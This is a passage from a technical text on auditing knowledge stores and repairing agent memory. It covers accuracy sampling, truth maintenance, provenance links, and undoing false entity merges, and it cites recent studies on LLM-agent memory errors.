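An audit is a search for errors among entries a store has already accepted. Han and colleagues audited clusters in their stream of easily confused supplier records. When a cluster reached 4, 8 or 16 members, the matcher again compared each member with the cluster's first record, and the program removed any member the matcher rejected. The audits raised the number of model calls per record from 2.37 to 3.00 and left F1 unchanged. A stricter rule for removing members changed precision by at most 0.4 percentage points.

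The audit used the same model and the same names and towns as the original decisions, which is probably why it achieved so little. An audit that added a registry number or a street address would at least give the matcher new evidence.

### What a random sample can miss

To estimate a store's accuracy, an auditor can check a random sample of triples against reliable sources. The number needed is approximately

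1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the expected accuracy, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 457 triples. The number hardly depends on the size of the store, so a few days of a person's time could be enough to audit millions of triples. If a language model does the checking instead, a larger sample won't correct its mistakes.

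An average can still hide a serious problem. Suppose the first GPTKB had placed "company" under "place", as in the earlier example, and a reasoning program had concluded that 56,000 companies were places. Those conclusions would make up about 0.06% of the store. A sample of 457 triples would miss all of them 78% of the time. If one appeared in the sample, the auditor would see it among about 23 other errors, with no sign that thousands more had the same cause.

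Average precision across the whole store is also slow to reveal a decline in new statements. NELL's average precision was still 74% when its newest statements had a precision of only 57%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends checking data in batches, so that people can act on problems while the work continues. One of its two methods, acceptance sampling, decides whether a batch is good enough without estimating its exact accuracy. For example, an auditor could check 59 triples from each batch and accept the batch only if all were correct. A batch with 5% errors would then pass about 5% of the time. The test is strict, since even a batch with 1% errors would pass only 55% of the time.

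### Sampling by entity

An auditor can check several triples about one company faster than the same number about different companies, because the auditor has to identify the company only once. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes sampling methods that save time this way. They group the triples, for example by entity, and sample groups instead of single triples. The two-stage version picks groups with probability proportional to their size, and the auditor checks at most a fixed number of triples in each.

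Choosing companies in proportion to their number of triples keeps the accuracy estimate unbiased. Suppose a store holds two companies, a falsely merged one with 90 triples, all wrong, and another with ten, all right. The store's accuracy is 10%. Choosing the two companies equally often and averaging their accuracies would give 50%, while choosing the merged company nine times out of ten would give 10%.

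Errors about one entity often occur together, so five triples about the same company tell an auditor less than five about different companies. With *m* triples from each entity and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With five triples per entity and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the auditor would need 1,371 triples instead of 457. But the auditor sees errors about the same company side by side and may notice a common cause. Sampling by entity helps less when one wrong statement about a class adds a single false conclusion to each of thousands of companies.

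*KGEval* (2016) uses the dependencies between statements so that people have to judge fewer of them. This resembles the shortcut that Gui and Shen analysed, so an auditor's mistake could presumably spread in the same way. Checking the statements that have the most others depending on them would be a better way to find a cascade of errors than random sampling, but it requires a record of which statements depend on which.

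### Labels and links

Provenance can be recorded as a label or a link. A label, such as "written by the agent", describes where a statement came from, but a model that reads it may ignore it. A link identifies the specific statements that another statement is based on, so a program can follow it and withdraw whatever depended on an error.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of labeling each record in their stores with its source. The labels did no harm in stores that started mostly true. In stores that started mostly false, they didn't reliably make the model copy fewer false records or prevent the stores from staying mostly false. Labels changed the outcome only when they were correlated with the truth. In the main experiment they weren't, because the agent's answers were about as reliable as the records it had read. The effect didn't grow steadily with the correlation in any of the five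 models, although Chen and colleagues suggested it would.

A label can be more useful when it marks a real difference in reliability. Evidence codes in biology, for example, separate laboratory results from inferences. Such labels help readers choose what to trust, but they don't identify the conclusions that earlier readers drew from a statement that later turned out to be false.

### Truth maintenance on three facts

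Programs that follow such links are much older than language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace the idea to the truth maintenance system that Doyle described in 1979. Such a system stores the justifications for each belief and withdraws the belief when none of them still holds.

Suppose the pipeline has wrongly matched notice 4, for sterile gloves, to Ardwen Marine:

| Fact | Rests on |
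|---|---|
| A. Ardwen Marine supplied sterile gloves | The match between notice 4 and Ardwen Marine |
| B. Ardwen Marine is a medical supplier | A |
| C. Ardwen Marine must keep batch records | B, and the rule that medical suppliers must keep them |

When the pipeline finds that the match is wrong, A loses its only justification, so the system marks it as "out". B depended on A and C depended on B, so they go "out" too. If a contract separately required Ardwen Marine to keep batch records, C would have a second justification and would stay "in". The system keeps the "out" facts and their justifications, and can restore them if the match turns out to be right.

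The system must not let two facts support each other in a circle. If a model had used B to interpret an ambiguous notice and extracted "Ardwen Marine supplies infusion pumps", that statement might later serve as evidence for B. Both could then remain accepted after A is removed, unless the system requires every chain of support to end in something outside the circle, such as a source document. De Kleer's later design (1986) stores the sets of assumptions under which each belief holds, so a program can compare what follows from different assumptions.

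Wang, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to agents that store notes in ordinary language. They tested it on 100 cases, each containing a chain of three dependent notes and some unrelated ones. New evidence contradicted the first note. The program then marked the second as needing verification and the third as useful only for questions about the past. Without this step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark also supplied the links between notes, which a real pipeline would have to find.

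### How much to withdraw

Without links from a source to the items derived from it, most of an error's consequences remain in use. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent memory systems after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent. The paper's own program withdraws everything derived from the source, which reduces the figure to 0% by design, as long as the links are complete.

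Withdrawing every descendant also removes useful material. Zhao and colleagues' program tries to rebuild withdrawn items from sources that are still valid, and returns them to use only if they pass a test. After corrections, even a version that attempted every possible repair restored only 49% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 36% on another.

Many conclusions derived from an error don't need repair. Suppose a company must keep batch records if it sells either sterile goods or medicines, and the knowledge base lists it as selling both. If the entry about medicines is false, the conclusion that the company must keep batch records still holds. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave an agent 24 facts about invented entities, six of them wrong, and had it store answers to yes/no questions that combined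 several facts. They corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

Even after the facts were corrected, the agent answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, compared with 99.6% when the program removed the conclusion. But only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong after the correction.

Chae and colleagues then compared ways of recording links between facts. In one, a language model listed only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, following these links from a fact reached about half of its descendants, but 95% to 100% of the descendants that needed repair. Random links of the same number and accuracy reached only about two thirds of those needing repair.

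The model's selection worked because it nearly always included enough facts to guarantee the conclusion on their own. In the example, a link to "sells sterile goods" is enough. As long as that statement holds, changing the statement about medicines can't affect the conclusion. If it stops holding, the program has to work out the answer again from all the relevant facts, including the unlinked one.

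Linking a conclusion only to facts whose removal would change it fails when the conclusion has more support than it needs. Removing either "sterile goods" or "medicines" alone doesn't change the conclusion, so the program would record no links, and the conclusion would remain even if both facts later proved false.

The saving depends on this redundancy. When each conclusion came from looking up one fact after another, such as a supplier's parent company and then that company's country, every link was necessary. The main experiment also used explicit rules, which made it clear which facts could affect an answer. A pipeline that puts stored facts into a prompt has no such rules. *MemShift* (2026) points out that a list of what a model read only approximates what its output depended on.

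Recording everything in the prompt is safer but makes the program withdraw more than it needs to. Recording too little is worse because, as *MemTX* (2026) notes, a program like this can never repair a derivation that nobody wrote down. The system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has a model extract the justifications from dialogue, but the model may miss some because it sees only part of the store.

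### Keeping raw records and discarding conclusions

Deleting an error leaves the statements derived from it in place unless the program can identify them, as in Li and colleagues' cleaning of Probase. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied in *More Memory, Worse Agents* can also infer a deleted rule again from their records of tasks that the rule guided. The paper calls this error reproduction.

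Wang and colleagues looked for this by flagging rules if the agent succeeded less often when it used them. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from flagged rules were flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 percentage points. They don't report how many rules were in each group, and a rule could also be flagged because the agent happened to use it on harder tasks.

They also tested a method that, every two rounds, deleted the lowest-scoring 20% of the rules that had been used at least three times. In six comparisons with an agent that stored rules without this pruning, the pruning agent succeeded more often in one, equally often in one and less often in four. The method also changed how the agent found and wrote rules, so pruning may not have caused the lower success.

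The paper's most successful design, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past tasks and discards the guidance. For each new task, the agent chooses between writing temporary guidance and reading similar records directly, based on which has worked better on similar tasks. The design also used the fewest model calls on average among the four memory designs. Errors can still carry over, because if temporary guidance leads to a bad action, the record of that action stays in the store and can mislead the agent later.

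In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stores its conclusions from past tasks as short lessons, each linked to a summary of the task and to the full record. They prompt the agent to open this evidence when a lesson is too vague, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent with links scored 90.2 on average, compared with 87.0 for an agent with the same lessons but no links, and 79.5 for one with no memory. Lee and colleagues also counted tasks that the agent usually solved without memory but failed with it. The rate was 4.5% with links and 6.5% without links. Chance explains some of these failures, since running the agent again without memory gave a rate of 9.7%. In a separate analysis of tasks that the agent had always solved without memory, wrong or misapplied lessons caused 13 failures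 with links and 26 without. These differences can't be attributed to the links alone, because only the agent with links was told to check its lessons.

This design never deletes or corrects a lesson, so the agent has to notice the problem again each time it comes across a bad one. In the three text-based environments, it opened the evidence in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. If many programs use the same knowledge base, it would be better to correct an entry once its evidence has proved it wrong.

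### Asking the model to find its own mistakes

When an answer is wrong, a program can try to trace the error to its source. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this on assistants that remember long conversations with images. Their program first checks the stage where the assistant answered from a record, then works back through the stages where it retrieved, updated and first wrote that record. It accepts a diagnosis only if it can find supporting evidence in memory. It then repairs the faulty stage and answers again.

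To learn how errors spread, researchers changed a stored fact to a plausible wrong value and compared the results with those of a harmless edit. The wrong value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points. The increase was 68 points when no other record or image supported the right answer, and 10 points when one did. In 97% of the resulting wrong answers, the model quoted the altered record as evidence.

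When told whether each answer was correct, the program identified the right stage in 67% of 247 failures caused by various planted errors and recovered the right answer in 62%. Without that information, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases where a fact had been changed to a plausible wrong value. If every version of a record contains the same wrong value, searching the store will appear to confirm it.

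In normal use, wrong answers aren't marked, so the program has to check every answer. On a benchmark of 1,711 questions, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of 1,244 right ones, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. The gain depended on the large share of wrong answers. At the same rates of correction and damage, the program would spoil more answers than it corrected if fewer than about 15% were wrong. Many knowledge bases are already more accurate than that, so a builder should measure both rates before letting a model repair one by itself. Jiang and colleagues discarded each repair before the next question, so they don't know whether errors would have accumulated across repairs.

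### Splitting clusters again

In entity resolution, repair means separating records that the pipeline has wrongly merged. The simplest incremental methods never do this. Han and colleagues cite *Incremental record linkage* (Gruenheid, Dong and Srivastava, 2014) as one of the methods that can split or repair existing clusters when new records arrive.

New records can reveal an old mistake. In the Ardwen example, the matcher linked notices 1 and 2 and notices 2 and 4, but rejected a match between 1 and 4. A program could choose the clustering that contradicts the fewest of the matcher's answers. Keeping the three notices together contradicts one answer, and so does moving notice 4 out, so the program has no reason to split them. Suppose a new notice then arrives from "Ardwen Marine, trading as Ardwen Ltd, Hull", and the matcher links it to 1 and 2 but rejects a match with 4. Keeping all four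 together now contradicts two answers, while separating notice 4 still contradicts only one. The program should therefore move notice 4 out, which undoes the false merge.

This works only if the program keeps the matcher's answers about individual pairs, including its rejections. If the matcher is given the whole cluster instead, it may accept new notices from either company. Each accepted notice would look like further support for the merge, and the program would have no evidence for splitting the cluster.

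Splitting a merged entity also requires revising the facts that were based on the merge. After notice 4 is separated, Ardwen Marine keeps the class "medical supplier" unless the store has recorded that this class came from the sterile gloves. With that record, the program can withdraw the class and choose a new one from the remaining notices.
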